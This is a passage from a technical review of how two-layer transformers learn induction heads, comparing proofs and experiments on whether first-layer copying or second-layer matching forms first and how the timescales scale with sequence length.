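The first version of the paper contradicts itself about the two learning rates. The main text says the first step needs a rate "an order of magnitude larger" than the second. But in the formal theorem, η₁ is of order 1/T² and η₂ is of order 1/T, so the first rate is smaller by a factor of T. A remark after the proof also says the second rate is much larger.

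The formal statement is the one that fits the calculation. The gradient for W is initially of order T², so a learning rate of 1/T² changes W by an amount of order one. The same rate changes v by only about 1/T, which leaves the first layer almost unchanged. The first layer's useful gradient is weaker, so that layer needs a larger rate. The formal statement also fits the experiments better, because a component with a weak gradient takes longer to learn at a constant rate, and the first layer is the slower one.

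Edelman and colleagues revised the analysis for NeurIPS 2024 and dropped the reversed sentence. The new proposition has η₁ of order at most 1/T² and η₂ of order at least T, so η₂ is larger by a factor of order T³ or more. The discussion that follows instead gives 1/T and a constant, which differ by a factor of order T. η₂ is larger in both, but the size of the gap remains unclear.

### The revised theorem without a curriculum

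The revised model applies a softmax to the first layer's position weights. Both W and v start at zero, so the first layer begins as a uniform average. In the first step, v gets exactly zero gradient because the first layer's output has no effect while W = 0. After that step, W is a mixture of the identity and a matrix whose entries are all equal, up to a smaller error. In the second step, v₁ grows fastest, and every other entry of v reaches at most a fixed fraction of v₁.

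The softmax probably makes the curriculum unnecessary. In the linear model, a weight three places back that is 60% as large as v₁ would remain a substantial error. A softmax depends on the differences between scores, so with a large enough second step, nearly all the attention goes to the previous token. That would explain why the proposition requires such a large η₂.

The proposition covers uniformly random two-state chains and a mixture of two kinds of sequences with any constant number of states. In the first kind, tokens are independent, so only their frequencies matter. In the second, all tokens are equally frequent in the long run, so only transitions matter. Nearly all of the gradient comes from the independent sequences in the first training step and from the other sequences in the second.

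Two steps produce the components of the circuit but do not complete it, so the endpoint is weaker than in the curriculum theorem. The final scores are a weighted sum of the bigram and unigram counts. The bigram part has the larger weight for uniformly random two-state chains and for mixtures with more than six states, but the unigram part does not vanish.

### The unigram plateau

In their joint-training experiments, Edelman and colleagues used two-layer, attention-only transformers with 100-token sequences, batches of 64 and the AdamW optimizer (Adam with weight decay). The loss first fell quickly to about the level of the unigram strategy. It then improved only slightly for a long time before a second rapid drop brought it close to the Bayes-optimal loss. The model's predictions were closest to those of the unigram strategy during the plateau, and shifted from these towards those of the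 bigram strategy during the second drop.

Ten runs with different random seeds all had this shape, though the drops came at different times. One-layer transformers stayed at the plateau even with ten times as much training. The plateau also appeared with more states, but clearly separating the unigram and bigram strategies then required sequences of 200 tokens.

Edelman and colleagues associate the first drop in the loss with the second layer and the second drop with the first layer's positional weights. The first association is hard to establish from the loss, because a transformer with uniform attention in both layers already predicts token frequencies if its value and output matrices work. The first drop may therefore have needed no matching, much like the early rise of O₂ in the trigger experiments.

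The simple strategy seems to delay the better one. Edelman and colleagues trained one transformer only on chains with equal long-run frequencies, for which counting tokens is useless. It learned much faster than a transformer whose training data also included 25% sequences of independent tokens, even though both were tested on the original distribution. Both learning curves count only the chains with equal long-run frequencies, so the sequences of independent tokens slowed learning themselves rather than merely replacing some of those chains.

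The first version of the paper suggests a mechanism in which the first layer moves towards the wrong solution until the second layer has aligned. While W is still nearly uniform, the gradient for v favours v₀, and a uniform W with a large v₀ is the unigram strategy. But in the theorem, the second layer aligns so quickly because token frequencies differ. Unigram information can therefore help W and hinder v, and the experiments suggest that in transformers the harm outweighs the benefit.

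When Edelman and colleagues trained the linear minimal model jointly, it spent little or no time at the unigram solution, although it can represent that solution. The revised model, which has a softmax and is initialized at zero, learned in two stages. Two layers that depend on each other therefore do not always produce a long plateau.

### The layers around the second drop

Attention in both layers of the transformer starts nearly uniform and ends with the pattern of an induction head. The attention maps can't show which layer learned first, because what the second layer attends to depends on what the first layer has stored. Edelman and colleagues point out that second-layer attention could look very different from its final state even if that layer's weights were nearly finished. In the first version of their paper, they therefore say the evidence that the second layer learns first is less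 clear in the transformer than in the minimal model. The revised version omits this qualification.

The alternating pattern is a more indirect clue. Shortly before the second drop, the first layer's positional weights began to favour odd distances over even ones, as in the table above. In a two-state run, the pattern was visible after 64,000 training sequences. The revised paper doesn't prove that the pattern must appear, but says a closer analysis of the second step would probably recover it.

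In the minimal model, this pattern can't arise while W is uniform, because the alternating part of the gradient is proportional to the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries. If the transformer behaves the same way, its second layer had begun to match tokens before the first layer finished learning to copy. That fits the order in both analyses, but we can't infer how strong the matching was, because even a very small diagonal would produce the same alternation.

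## Later proofs that reuse the first-layer-first schedule

Several later proofs train copying before matching, as Nichani and colleagues did, and apply this order to new tasks or architectures. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) follow the second layer's training from start to finish and find a long plateau before the induction head appears. Joint training often produces such plateaus too, so it matters which weights were free to move during this one.

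### A target with an easy part and a hard part

Each input is a sequence of L independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the model has to output two numbers. The first is a multiple of x_{L−2}, the token two places before the current one. Wang and colleagues call this the 4-gram component, because a 4-gram model predicts each token from the three before it. The second is a multiple of

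Σ_s x_s · softmax(w*² x_L x_{s−1}),

where the softmax runs over the positions s. This is the output of an induction head with matching strength w*². It averages the tokens and gives more weight to x_s if x_L times the token before x_s is large.

The 4-gram part is weighted by α*/(1 + α*) and the induction part by 1/(1 + α*), where α* is a constant. Training follows gradient flow on the population squared error.

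These tokens carry no information about one another, unlike the tokens of an in-context Markov chain. The model learns an induction head only because the target contains one, and the best matching strength is finite.

### Six weights in two stages

The simplified model has six trainable weights, which all start at a small value σ:

- The first layer has one weight, p₁. Its attention shrinks by a factor of e^(−p₁) with each further step back, so a large p₁ means that each position copies the previous token.
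- The second layer's positional head has a similar weight p₂ and an output weight g. This head can learn the 4-gram part.
- The second layer's matching head has a query weight w_Q, a key weight w_K and an output weight h. Its matching strength is w_Q w_K.

Stage I trains p₁ alone, and stage II freezes it and trains the other five parameters together. Wang and colleagues prove that p₁ tends to infinity in stage I, and their analysis of stage II sets it to infinity. Stage II therefore starts with perfect copies, which stage I would need infinite time to produce.

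The 4-gram loss, not the induction task, trains the first layer to copy the previous token, and the induction head later uses those copies. The main text starts every weight at σ, but the proof for stage I sets w_Q and w_K to zero. The matching head then outputs a plain average regardless of what the first layer stores, so only the 4-gram loss can change p₁. The positional head needs x_{L−2}, which position L − 1 will hold once the first layer copies the previous token.

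The proof also bounds the speed of stage I:

dp₁/dt ≥ 2α*σe^(−p₁) / ((1 + α*)(L − 2)).

Under this bound, misplaced attention falls as 1/t, and reducing it to a small fraction δ takes time of order L/(σδ). The simulation used α* = 1, L = 40 and σ = 0.01, and trained each stage for 100,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.1. With these values, the bound guarantees only about 70% of the attention on the previous token by the end of stage I. Unlike the second stage in the theorem, the simulated one may therefore have started with copies of the previous token that were noticeably mixed with other tokens.

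### Four phases, all in stage II

The theorem divides stage II into four phases, for long sequences and small σ. Time starts at zero when stage II begins.

| Phase | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| I. Partial learning | At least 99% of the 4-gram loss disappears, while at least 99% of the induction loss remains | Within a time of constant order |
| II. Plateau | The induction loss hardly changes | Until a time of order (1 + α*)² L log(1/σ) / w*² |
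| III. Emergence | The induction loss falls from 99% to 1% of its plateau value | Ends at a time of the same order |
| IV. Convergence | The 4-gram loss falls like 1/t, and the induction loss falls exponentially | From then on |

During the plateau, w_Q and w_K stay equal and grow exponentially from σ, at a rate of order w*²/((1 + α*)²L). They must grow by a factor of about w*/σ, which is why the plateau's length includes a logarithm.

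The theorem gives the plateau's loss at a time of order L, which is roughly how long h needs to approach its final value while the matching strength is still negligible. By then the head outputs about the right multiple of a plain average, much like the unigram strategy in the Markov-chain experiments.

Emergence is sudden only if σ is extremely small, because emergence itself should take time of order L, without the logarithm. For the values in the simulation, a rough calculation suggests that w_Q and w_K have to grow about 3.5-fold before the induction loss falls by 1%, and a further 13-fold before it falls by 99%, so emergence would last longer than the plateau.

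### Which parts the schedule supplies

All five second-layer weights can move throughout the 4-gram and induction phases, so the order of the two tasks comes from the training dynamics rather than from a freeze between them. But the two heads have separate weights and outputs, and with p₁ fixed, each follows the same curve it would follow if the other were absent. This plateau therefore differs from the one that Edelman and colleagues observed, where a simpler strategy seemed to delay the better one.

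Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between the tasks. The induction part contributes a much smaller loss, and the matching head depends on its small weights quadratically, whereas the positional head depends on p₂ linearly. The second reason is doubtful because the constant bound on phase I seems to rest on an error. While p₂ is small, the positional head gives only about p₂ of its attention to the position it needs, so g grows at a rate proportional to p₂. The appendix inverts this factor, so g appears to grow almost at once. With the correct factor, g and p₂ speed up each other's growth, like u and v in the toy model, and phase I takes time of order log(1/σ).

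The 4-gram part still comes first, but the gap now comes mainly from the factor L and no longer depends on σ. An average of many independent numbers is close to zero, so the induction part contributes little loss and has a weak gradient. By contrast, in the causal-structure proof by Nichani and colleagues, once copying is correct, the matching strength grows at a speed that doesn't shrink with sequence length. It is also a single weight there, so its growth doesn't depend on another weight growing first. The length of the plateau therefore depends on the task and on how the model represents matching, and it may not scale the same way for other induction heads.

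The schedule supplies the perfect copies, but the four phases don't include the time needed to make them. For the values in the simulation, the stage I bound gives about 380,000 units of time for 99% correct copying, while the plateau formula, ignoring constants, gives about 3,000. First-layer copying could therefore be by far the slowest part of the run.

Joint training would probably shorten it greatly. The following estimate is rough and isn't in the paper. The correct token's contribution to the 4-gram output is proportional to the product of three factors: the first layer's attention to the previous token, the positional head's attention to the right position, and g. If all three start near σ and each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, they become large after a time of order 1/σ. In stage I, however, g is frozen at σ and p₂ is frozen at or near zero, so the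 signal to the first layer never gets stronger.

The proof assumes that L is at least of order 1/σ. Under joint training, the model should therefore still learn the 4-gram part before the induction head, but it should learn copying alongside the 4-gram part instead of before it.

### Experiments without the schedule

Wang and colleagues use the two-stage schedule in their main run on the mixed target. With the set-up otherwise unchanged, replacing the normal distribution with random signs made almost no difference. In a 100-dimensional version of the same set-up, gradient descent stayed on the plateau for the whole run, while Adam escaped after several smaller plateaus.

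The paper also reports experiments that train both layers together on other tasks. One used a standard two-layer transformer with two heads per layer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The loss had a clear plateau. The positional weights grew first, while the query and key weights grew slowly and then roughly exponentially as the loss left the plateau. This supports the idea that the model learns positional attention faster than matching in ordinary training. But the curves combine the weights of both layers and all heads, so they can't show whether the first layer learned before the second. The paper also doesn't identify an induction head in this model.

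The other joint-training experiment used an induction head that matches the last three tokens instead of one. A transformer with eight heads and eight-dimensional vectors learned the task, but one with two heads and two-dimensional vectors failed. In an eight-head model, a linear probe (a linear map fitted to recover information from a layer's output) recovered the nearby tokens from the first layer more accurately as training progressed. The first layer therefore took on its expected role without any freezing. The experiment has no matching measurement for the second layer, so it doesn't show which layer learned first.

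### Chains of any order and one trained scalar

*What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can implement the right counting rule for Markov chains of any order k, in which each token depends on the previous k tokens. Its other main result, a convergence theorem for training, covers only k = 1.

In the construction for order k, the first layer spreads its attention over the previous k tokens with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on. The unequal weights let a single vector record the order of the tokens, since with equal weights A B and B A would give the same vector. A feed-forward layer then computes the corresponding vector for the k tokens ending at the current position, and the second layer compares the two kinds of vector.

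The training theorem assumes that this feed-forward layer already works, even if the first layer's copies are poor. For k = 1 this assumption is harmless, because the required vector is the current token, which a skip connection can supply. For larger k, the vector must also contain earlier tokens, which the model gets from the first layer.

The trainable weights are a score for each distance back, shared by all positions, and the matching strength a₂. Training has two stages:

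1. Gradient descent trains the distance scores, with a₂ frozen and the layer normalisation removed.
2. The scores are frozen, layer normalisation returns, and gradient descent trains a₂ at its own learning rate.

With suitable learning rates and stage lengths, the final loss satisfies the same form of bound as in the causal-structure theorem.

Layer normalisation rescales the stored copies to length one, so restoring it changes the loss as a function of the weights. The match score changes from a₂ times the current token's share of the stored copy to a₂ times the cosine of the angle between the current token's vector and the stored copy. If a position stores an equal mixture of ten symbols, the share is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.32 for each of them. For a nearly perfect copy, the share and the cosine are either both close to zero or both close to one, so restoring normalisation does little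 harm at the end of a successful first stage.

Joint training has no such moment at which to switch. If normalisation is present from the start, the match score is no longer linear in the first layer's attention, and the mutual-information argument for stage 1 would need to be extended. If normalisation is absent throughout, the earlier estimate for a first layer with shared scores applies, but without the factor S − 1, because a₂ is a single weight. At equal learning rates, the previous position's lead is then about a₂²/2, or one half when a₂ reaches one. The two layers learn at more similar speeds here than in the causal-structure model, but when a₂ reaches one, position 19 would still give its parent only about 8% of its attention.

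The paper also shows attention maps from a two-layer, single-head transformer trained, apparently in the ordinary way, on chains of order three. First-layer attention increases with distance over the previous three tokens and is zero for earlier ones. The second layer is close to the ideal matching pattern. This suggests that training can produce the construction well outside the cases the theorem covers, but the maps show the model only after training.

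### Deeper circuits and several parents

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) extends training in stages beyond two layers. The task alternates between k permutations (reorderings of N elements) listed in the input and k hidden ones that are the same for every input. Starting from a given element, the model has to apply all 2k in the right order. It can read the listed permutations from the input but must store the hidden ones in its weights.

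A transformer with log₂k + 1 attention layers can compute k hops. The first layer makes one hop by looking up a hidden permutation and combining it with a listed one. Each later layer joins two hops of equal length into one twice as long, so eight hops take four layers. In the proof, the layers are trained one after another, with one gradient step each.

Here the choice of training data matters at least as much as freezing the layers. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove a lower bound for statistical query learners, which see only approximate averages over the data. Gradient descent behaves approximately like such a learner. If all the training examples have k hops, the learner needs a number of queries or a precision that is exponential in k. The bound doesn't depend on the layers' training order, so unfreezing them wouldn't avoid it.

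If easier examples are added and training goes from one hop to two, then four and so on, the number of samples needed is only polynomial in N and k. A second theorem gives a similar guarantee when all these examples are mixed from the start, so the data don't have to arrive in order of difficulty. Whether the layers have to be trained in order is a separate question.

| Proof | What trains, in order | Joint run reported |
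|---|---|---|
| Wang, E and colleagues | First-layer positional weight; then all five second-layer weights | None on the mixed target; runs on WikiText-2 and a three-token induction head |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | First-layer distance scores; then the matching strength | Apparently, on third-order chains; final attention maps |
| Wang, Nichani and colleagues | Each layer in turn, with one gradient step each | A run with a standard transformer |

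Causal graphs in which a token has several parents create a further difficulty. Several attention heads may settle on the same parent and leave the other parents with almost no attention. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) calls this head collapse. The paper studies gradient ascent on an objective chosen for the problem, so it changes the training objective as well as the training procedure. Collapse isn't inevitable with an ordinary loss, since each head learned to attend to a different parent in the multi-head runs by Nichani and colleagues.

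## Induction heads under joint training: order and timescales

None of the proofs so far covers a long run in which two attention layers both keep learning. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, come much closer. They start a two-layer model with every weight at zero, update all the weights at every step, and prove that 19 numbers describe the whole run, however large the model is. They then keep only three of those numbers, a step they justify by experiment rather than proof, and prove the order in which the three grow.

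### Item-label pairs

Each sequence lists N items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items. The model has to output that item's label. For example, after A X B Y A, the answer is X. An ordinary induction head solves this task if its first layer copies each item into the representation of the label that follows it.

Items and labels are random vectors with D entries, drawn afresh for every sequence, so the model can't memorise any pair. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with the two halves swapped. The first layer can therefore learn to match a position vector with its swapped version, but it can't learn a rule tied to fixed positions, such as position 7 attending to position 6. The final item has no position vector. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the correct label.

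The model is a disentangled transformer with two single-head attention layers and a linear output layer. In each attention layer, one matrix replaces the query and key matrices, and there is no value matrix. Both layers use softmax attention, so the model is not linear. It has 28D² weights, or 28,672 when D = 32.

### How symmetry leaves 19 numbers

The reduction assumes that all weights start at zero, that gradient descent uses the population loss, and that the data distribution stays the same when one rotation is applied to all the items and labels and another to all the position vectors. Independent Gaussian entries satisfy the rotation condition.

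The proof is an induction over training steps. Suppose the part of the first attention matrix that compares contents (items and labels) is currently a multiple of the identity. Rotating every item and label then leaves the attention scores unchanged, because they depend only on inner products. The output rotates along with the correct label, so the loss is unchanged too. Since the rotated data are as likely as the original, the rotation must also leave the average gradient for this part of the matrix unchanged.

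Very few matrices stay the same when coordinates are exchanged or their signs are flipped. Flipping the sign of one coordinate negates each off-diagonal entry in its row and column, so those entries must be zero. Exchanging two coordinates exchanges their diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. The matrix must therefore be a multiple of the identity, and it remains one after the next gradient step. Parts of the matrix that compare contents with positions must be zero, since the sign of one kind of vector can be flipped without flipping the other.

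The rotations in the proof have to preserve the relation between a position vector and its swapped partner. A part that compares positions can therefore contain the swap matrix as well as the identity, so it has two free numbers, one for each matrix.

| Weights | What they do | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | Compare contents with contents (1) and positions with positions (2) | 3 |
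| Second attention layer | Compare original and stored contents (4) and original and stored positions (8) | 12 |
| Output layer | Read contents from four places in the residual stream | 4 |

This theorem applies to full joint training, in which all three matrices change, and it holds at every step for any learning rate. It restricts the values the weights can take, but it doesn't establish which of the 19 numbers grow, in what order, or whether the loss ever becomes small.

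The proof also does not cover weights that start slightly away from zero. Muşat and colleagues treat zero as a reasonable approximation to a small random start, and they found the predicted structure after ordinary stochastic gradient descent, where sampling noise constantly pushes the weights off the 19-dimensional subspace. This is good evidence that small departures from the subspace stay small in this model, but the proof does not bound them.

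### The three that form the circuit

Three of the 19 numbers ended up clearly larger than the rest, and together they make an induction head:

- The copying weight α makes each label attend to its own item.
- The matching strength β makes the final item attend to positions that have stored a copy of it.
- The output weight γ passes on whatever the second layer retrieves.

To test whether the other 16 numbers help, Muşat and colleagues retrained the model with everything except these three held at zero. With D = 32 and N = 16, the curves looked very similar and the circuit formed slightly sooner. They also show pairs of runs for other sizes. The evidence that the three numbers suffice is therefore empirical and comes from a handful of settings.

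The paper doesn't discuss the reason for the small speed-up, but the model's equations point to a likely one. At zero weights, both attention layers return the same plain average to the final position, and the output layer can read either one. The output weight for the first layer's average therefore initially grows at the same rate as γ. While both weights contribute to the output, γ is smaller than it would be alone. This also makes the gradient for β smaller, because it is proportional to γ.

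### Three speeds from one loss

To prove the theorem on order, Muşat and colleagues simplify the problem. They train only α, β and γ, which start at zero and follow gradient flow with a learning rate of one. All items, labels and position vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, which requires D to be at least 2N. No position may attend to itself. The final item always comes from the last pair, but the model can't use this because position vectors are random.

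The last label, at position 2N, can see 2N − 1 earlier positions. It attends to its own item with weight

c = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2),

which is 1/(2N − 1) at the start. The final item compares itself with the stored copies. Only the last label has stored any of it, so that position gets the score βc and all others get zero. With s = e^(βc), the weight on the correct label is s/(s + 2N − 1), and the loss is

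L = γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + 1.

Everything about the order follows from differentiating this expression.

**Output weight.** While α and β are near zero, the second layer returns an average of 2N vectors, one of which is the correct label. Passing on this average is slightly better than outputting nothing, and

dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/N.

The output weight therefore reaches one half after about 0.69N units of time and settles near one. The loss falls only slightly, from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.995 for N = 100 pairs.

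**Matching strength.** Once γ is near one, the loss would fall if the second layer attended more to the correct label. As in the trigger-token task, the untrained first layer's averages already put a little of each item at its label. This signal has size 1/(2N), and the second layer's nearly uniform attention contributes another factor of 1/N:

dβ/dt ≈ γe^α / (2N²).

**Copying weight.** As in the earlier models, the first layer gets no gradient until matching has begun. The exact relation between the two speeds is

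dα/dt = β · (2N − 2)/(e^α + 2N − 2) · dβ/dt.

In long sequences the fraction is close to one until copying is well advanced, so α lags behind β as long as β is below one. Integrating the relation gives a quantity that training can't change, much like u² − v² in the toy model:

α + (e^α − 1)/(2N − 2) = β²/2.

The paper relies only on comparing speeds, but the conserved quantity makes the order easy to see. When β reaches one half, α is at most one eighth, and by the time α reaches one half, β is slightly above one. The rough estimate for Markov chains with shared distance scores gave the same relation.

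### The theorem on emergence times

Muşat and colleagues say that a number has emerged when it first reaches one half. Under the assumptions above, they prove that γ emerges first, then β, then α, and that for large N the times are of order

T_γ ~ N, T_β ~ N², T_α ~ N².

They define the induction head as having arrived once all three have emerged, which takes time on the order of N², where N is the number of pairs, with matching upper and lower bounds. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes it take about four times as long.

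The proof bounds each gradient within successive ranges of the three numbers. It shows that in the last range, α needs at most about 4N² more units of time after β has emerged. The shorter sketch in the main text describes α's speed in this range as of smaller order than 1/N². This conflicts with the lower bound of order 1/N² proved in the appendix, which matches the formula.

The discussion in the paper describes copying as emerging quickly once the other two numbers are in place. That is true only of its final stretch. If we set γ to one and use α ≈ β²/2, the equation for β becomes

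dβ/dt ≈ e^(β²/2) / (2N²),

and we can integrate it. The matching strength reaches one half at about 0.96N² and the copying weight reaches one half at about 1.71N². So α needs another 0.75N² after β has emerged, not much less than β needed from the start. After that, each number speeds up the other. The approximate solution blows up at √(2π)N², or about 2.51N², which in the exact equations is roughly when the circuit starts to work.

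The paper does not give the constants in this calculation, but they show how early in the run a threshold of one half is reached. Here is the whole run for N = 100.

| Event | Time | β | α | Last label's attention on its item | Final attention on the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| γ reaches ½ | 70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| β reaches ½ | 9,700 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
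| α reaches ½ | 17,200 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| α catches up with β | 24,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Copying is half complete | about 25,000 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 50% | 3% |
| Matching is half complete | soon after | 5.9 | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |

Under the paper's definition, the induction head forms at time 17,200, when the loss is still about 0.995 and the model does little more than average. The theorem covers training only up to that point and doesn't prove that the loss then goes to zero. The rough calculation suggests that it does, and that the time until the circuit works is also of order N². The theorem's exponent would therefore probably be the same under a stricter definition, although the proof doesn't cover one.

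### Which layer looks first

The last two rows of the table reverse the order. Matching is ahead in the weights for nearly the entire run, but copying is ahead in what the layers attend to, because second-layer attention depends on what the first layer has stored. When the last label already gives half of its attention to its item, the second layer gives the correct label only 3% of its attention.

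The copying attention pattern rises from 10% to 50% of its possible attention in about 1% of the run, and the matching pattern follows almost immediately. Anyone who recorded only attention maps, at ordinary intervals, would probably conclude that both layers learned at the same time.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports a similar result in a standard transformer trained jointly on a copying task. At about step 200, as the loss dropped, first-layer heads began attending to the previous token and second-layer heads began attending like induction heads. The scores measure attention, so this result is consistent with the matching weights having started to grow earlier, but doesn't confirm it.

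### How far the experiments go

Muşat and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment, and each supports a different part of the argument.

| Model | What could change | What the experiment shows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard two-layer transformer, one head per layer | All weights, from a random start | The finished weights form an induction head |
| Disentangled transformer | All 28D² weights | The 19-number structure, with three numbers dominating |
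| Disentangled transformer | α, β and γ only | Order and growth of the emergence times with N |

The standard transformer had 2,048-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Each sequence had eight pairs and a final item. Training took 300 steps of AdamW, with 512 new sequences per step. The trained weights show copying in the first layer and matching in the second, so joint training with separate query, key and value matrices also produced the circuit. The authors analyzed this model at the end of training and don't report when each part formed.

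The runs that left all the disentangled model's weights free used Gaussian vectors of squared length about D, while the theorem uses orthonormal vectors. This makes match scores much larger for the same weights, so the times in these runs aren't comparable with the formulas above. In these runs, the final item could also come from any pair.

The third experiment measured emergence times for different numbers of pairs, N, under the theorem's data assumptions, with D = 256. The order of emergence matched the prediction. The authors find that the total time agrees with a quadratic curve plotted beside it, but they give no fitted exponent. The range of N is limited because orthonormal vectors with D = 256 allow at most 128 pairs.

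They also lowered the threshold for α and β from 0.5 to 0.1 to separate the two more clearly. In the approximate solution, α takes about 1.8 times as long as β with a threshold of 0.5, and about 4.3 times as long with a threshold of 0.1. The order is the same with both thresholds, but the size of the gap depends partly on which one is used.

The paper reports no run with a different order, but it measures emergence times only in the three-number model that the theorem describes. The experiment therefore checks the asymptotic analysis and the effect of finite steps, but not whether the order holds in a standard transformer.

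### The same model trained in stages

This order reverses the one in the proofs that train copying before matching, and it agrees with the three gradient steps that Bietti and colleagues derived for trigger tokens. The unfrozen causal-structure model also seemed to strengthen its matching first. Here the order is a theorem about continuous training of all three components together, not an estimate of the first few steps.

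The three-number model is simple enough to compare the schedules directly, which the paper doesn't do. Suppose γ is already one and we freeze the matching strength at a small positive value β₀ while the copying weight learns. Its speed is then β₀e^α/(2N²), and the last label's attention concentrates on its item after about

2N²/β₀

units of time. If β₀ is a constant, such as 0.01, the first stage has the same timescale as joint training but takes about eighty times as long. If β₀ has to shrink like N^(−3/2), as the causal-structure proof requires of its own β₀, the first stage takes time of order N^(7/2). Apart from a logarithm, this is the same power of the sequence length as in that proof's bound. For N = 100 it comes to about 20 million units of time, against 25,000 for joint training.

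In the second stage, with copying complete, β initially grows at a rate of s/N instead of 1/N², so matching takes time of order N. In this model, both schedules produce the same circuit, a working induction head, but freezing the second layer reverses the order in which copying and matching are learned and can change the exponent of the timescale.

### How much the order depends on

The margin between matching and copying is small. If the first layer's learning rate were four times the second's, the conserved relation would become α ≈ 2β², and both would reach one half together. At any higher ratio, α would emerge before β, although β would still have to start growing first. Adam's separate step sizes could easily produce a ratio that large, and the standard transformer in the experiments used a variant of Adam. The output weight's lead over the other two is much more robust because it grows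 in proportion to N.

Placing the final item in the last pair also affects the timescale. An untrained first layer stores an item most clearly when few positions come before it, so the last pair is the hardest case. If the final item is equally likely to come from any pair, a similar calculation shows that β initially grows faster by a factor of about log N + 1, which is 3.7 for N = 16. The early rows of the causal-structure model contributed a logarithm in the same way. Since all positions share one copying weight, learning from early pairs also helps with late ones. The total time would then probably grow slightly more slowly than N².

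Increasing the width D slows training. Each of the three numbers multiplies a D × D matrix with D nonzero entries, and gradient descent on the full matrix changes the number D times more slowly than gradient descent on the number itself. All three slow equally, so their order stays the same. However, the vectors can be orthonormal only if D is at least 2N. If D grows in proportion to N, the number of pairs, then the number of steps at a fixed learning rate grows like N³. The experiment couldn't show this because D stayed at 256.

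The quadratic slowdown is also specific to a task in which a longer context only adds distractors. Muşat and colleagues suggest that natural text may reduce the slowdown, since related words tend to occur in bursts, which brings an item closer to its earlier occurrence. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports the opposite of a slowdown, with language models trained on longer contexts forming induction heads earlier. The paper attributes this to more tokens in each update and more repeated word pairs in a long text. Longer contexts should also make retrieval harder, according to the paper, but in ordinary next-token prediction the other two effects seem to outweigh this. The number of training steps needed to form induction heads therefore need not grow with context length in a language model, even if the mechanism behind the N² law also operates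 there.

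## The order in which heads form in ordinarily trained transformers

Researchers knew that induction heads form abruptly in language models before they had proofs about how this happens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, some heads began to attend like induction heads between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the loss curve had a small bump and the models became much better at using earlier context to predict later tokens. One-layer models showed no such change. For the larger models, the analysis covered only about 15 points in training, too few to show which layer's part of the circuit formed first.

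Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both. In this "smeared key" design, each head compares the current token with a trainable mixture of two keys, one from the attended position and one from the position before it. In-context learning then appeared even in one-layer models, and earlier than usual in deeper ones. Part of the usual delay is therefore probably the time the first layer takes to learn copying. But models with smeared keys barely have to learn copying, so they can't show whether copying or matching comes first in a model that has to learn both.

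### Three ways to date an induction head

An induction head can seem to form earlier or later depending on what one measures. Its weights may start to move within the first few steps, with no visible effect. Its attention pattern appears once the right position's score is large enough to stand out from hundreds of others in the softmax. The loss falls clearly only when the model also turns the attended token into a confident prediction. In the three-number model of Muşat and colleagues, matching was ahead of copying in the weights but behind it in the attention patterns, so one has to specify the measure when making a claim about order.

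Induction heads can appear long before a model answers correctly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, and also examined public checkpoints of six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper used random sequences repeated twice to measure how strongly heads attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, how much each head directly raises the score of the right answer, and how often the model's top prediction is right. The first two measures rose almost together, and accuracy rose later.

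The paper fits an equation to each measure. For attention, the number of updates before the rise is about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the batch size and C the context length. Model size did not significantly improve the prediction. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the fitted equations put the rise in attention at about 2,900 updates, the rise in direct contribution at 3,200 and the rise in accuracy at 9,200. With B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, they put attention at about 410 updates and accuracy at about 450. These comparisons are rough. In the small-batch case, for example, the later checkpoints were about 6,100 updates apart. They still suggest that the delay between attention and accuracy depends heavily on the training set-up.

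None of these measures tracks first-layer copying, so the equations predict when the induction pattern appears but not which layer learned its part first.

### Previous-token heads before induction heads

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence of the order in which heads form in a language model. They trained a two-layer, attention-only model with about three million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. To divide training into stages, they estimated how freely the weights could change without affecting the loss, and placed a boundary wherever this estimate levelled off.

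The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer sequences. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning also improved. Training runs with different random seeds went through similar stages. A follow-up, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), uses the same stages as a timeline for studying individual heads.

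By this measure, copying in the first layer appeared first, as in the causal-structure proof. But the measure is based on attention, so the weights for matching could have started to grow during the third stage or earlier.

Natural text may also favor copying because attending to the previous token helps a model predict common phrases, even if it has no induction head. In-context Markov chains don't provide this benefit. The previous-token heads in this model may therefore have formed partly for another task, much as the 4-gram loss trains the first layer in the proof by Wang, E and colleagues.

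### The first steps of ordinary training

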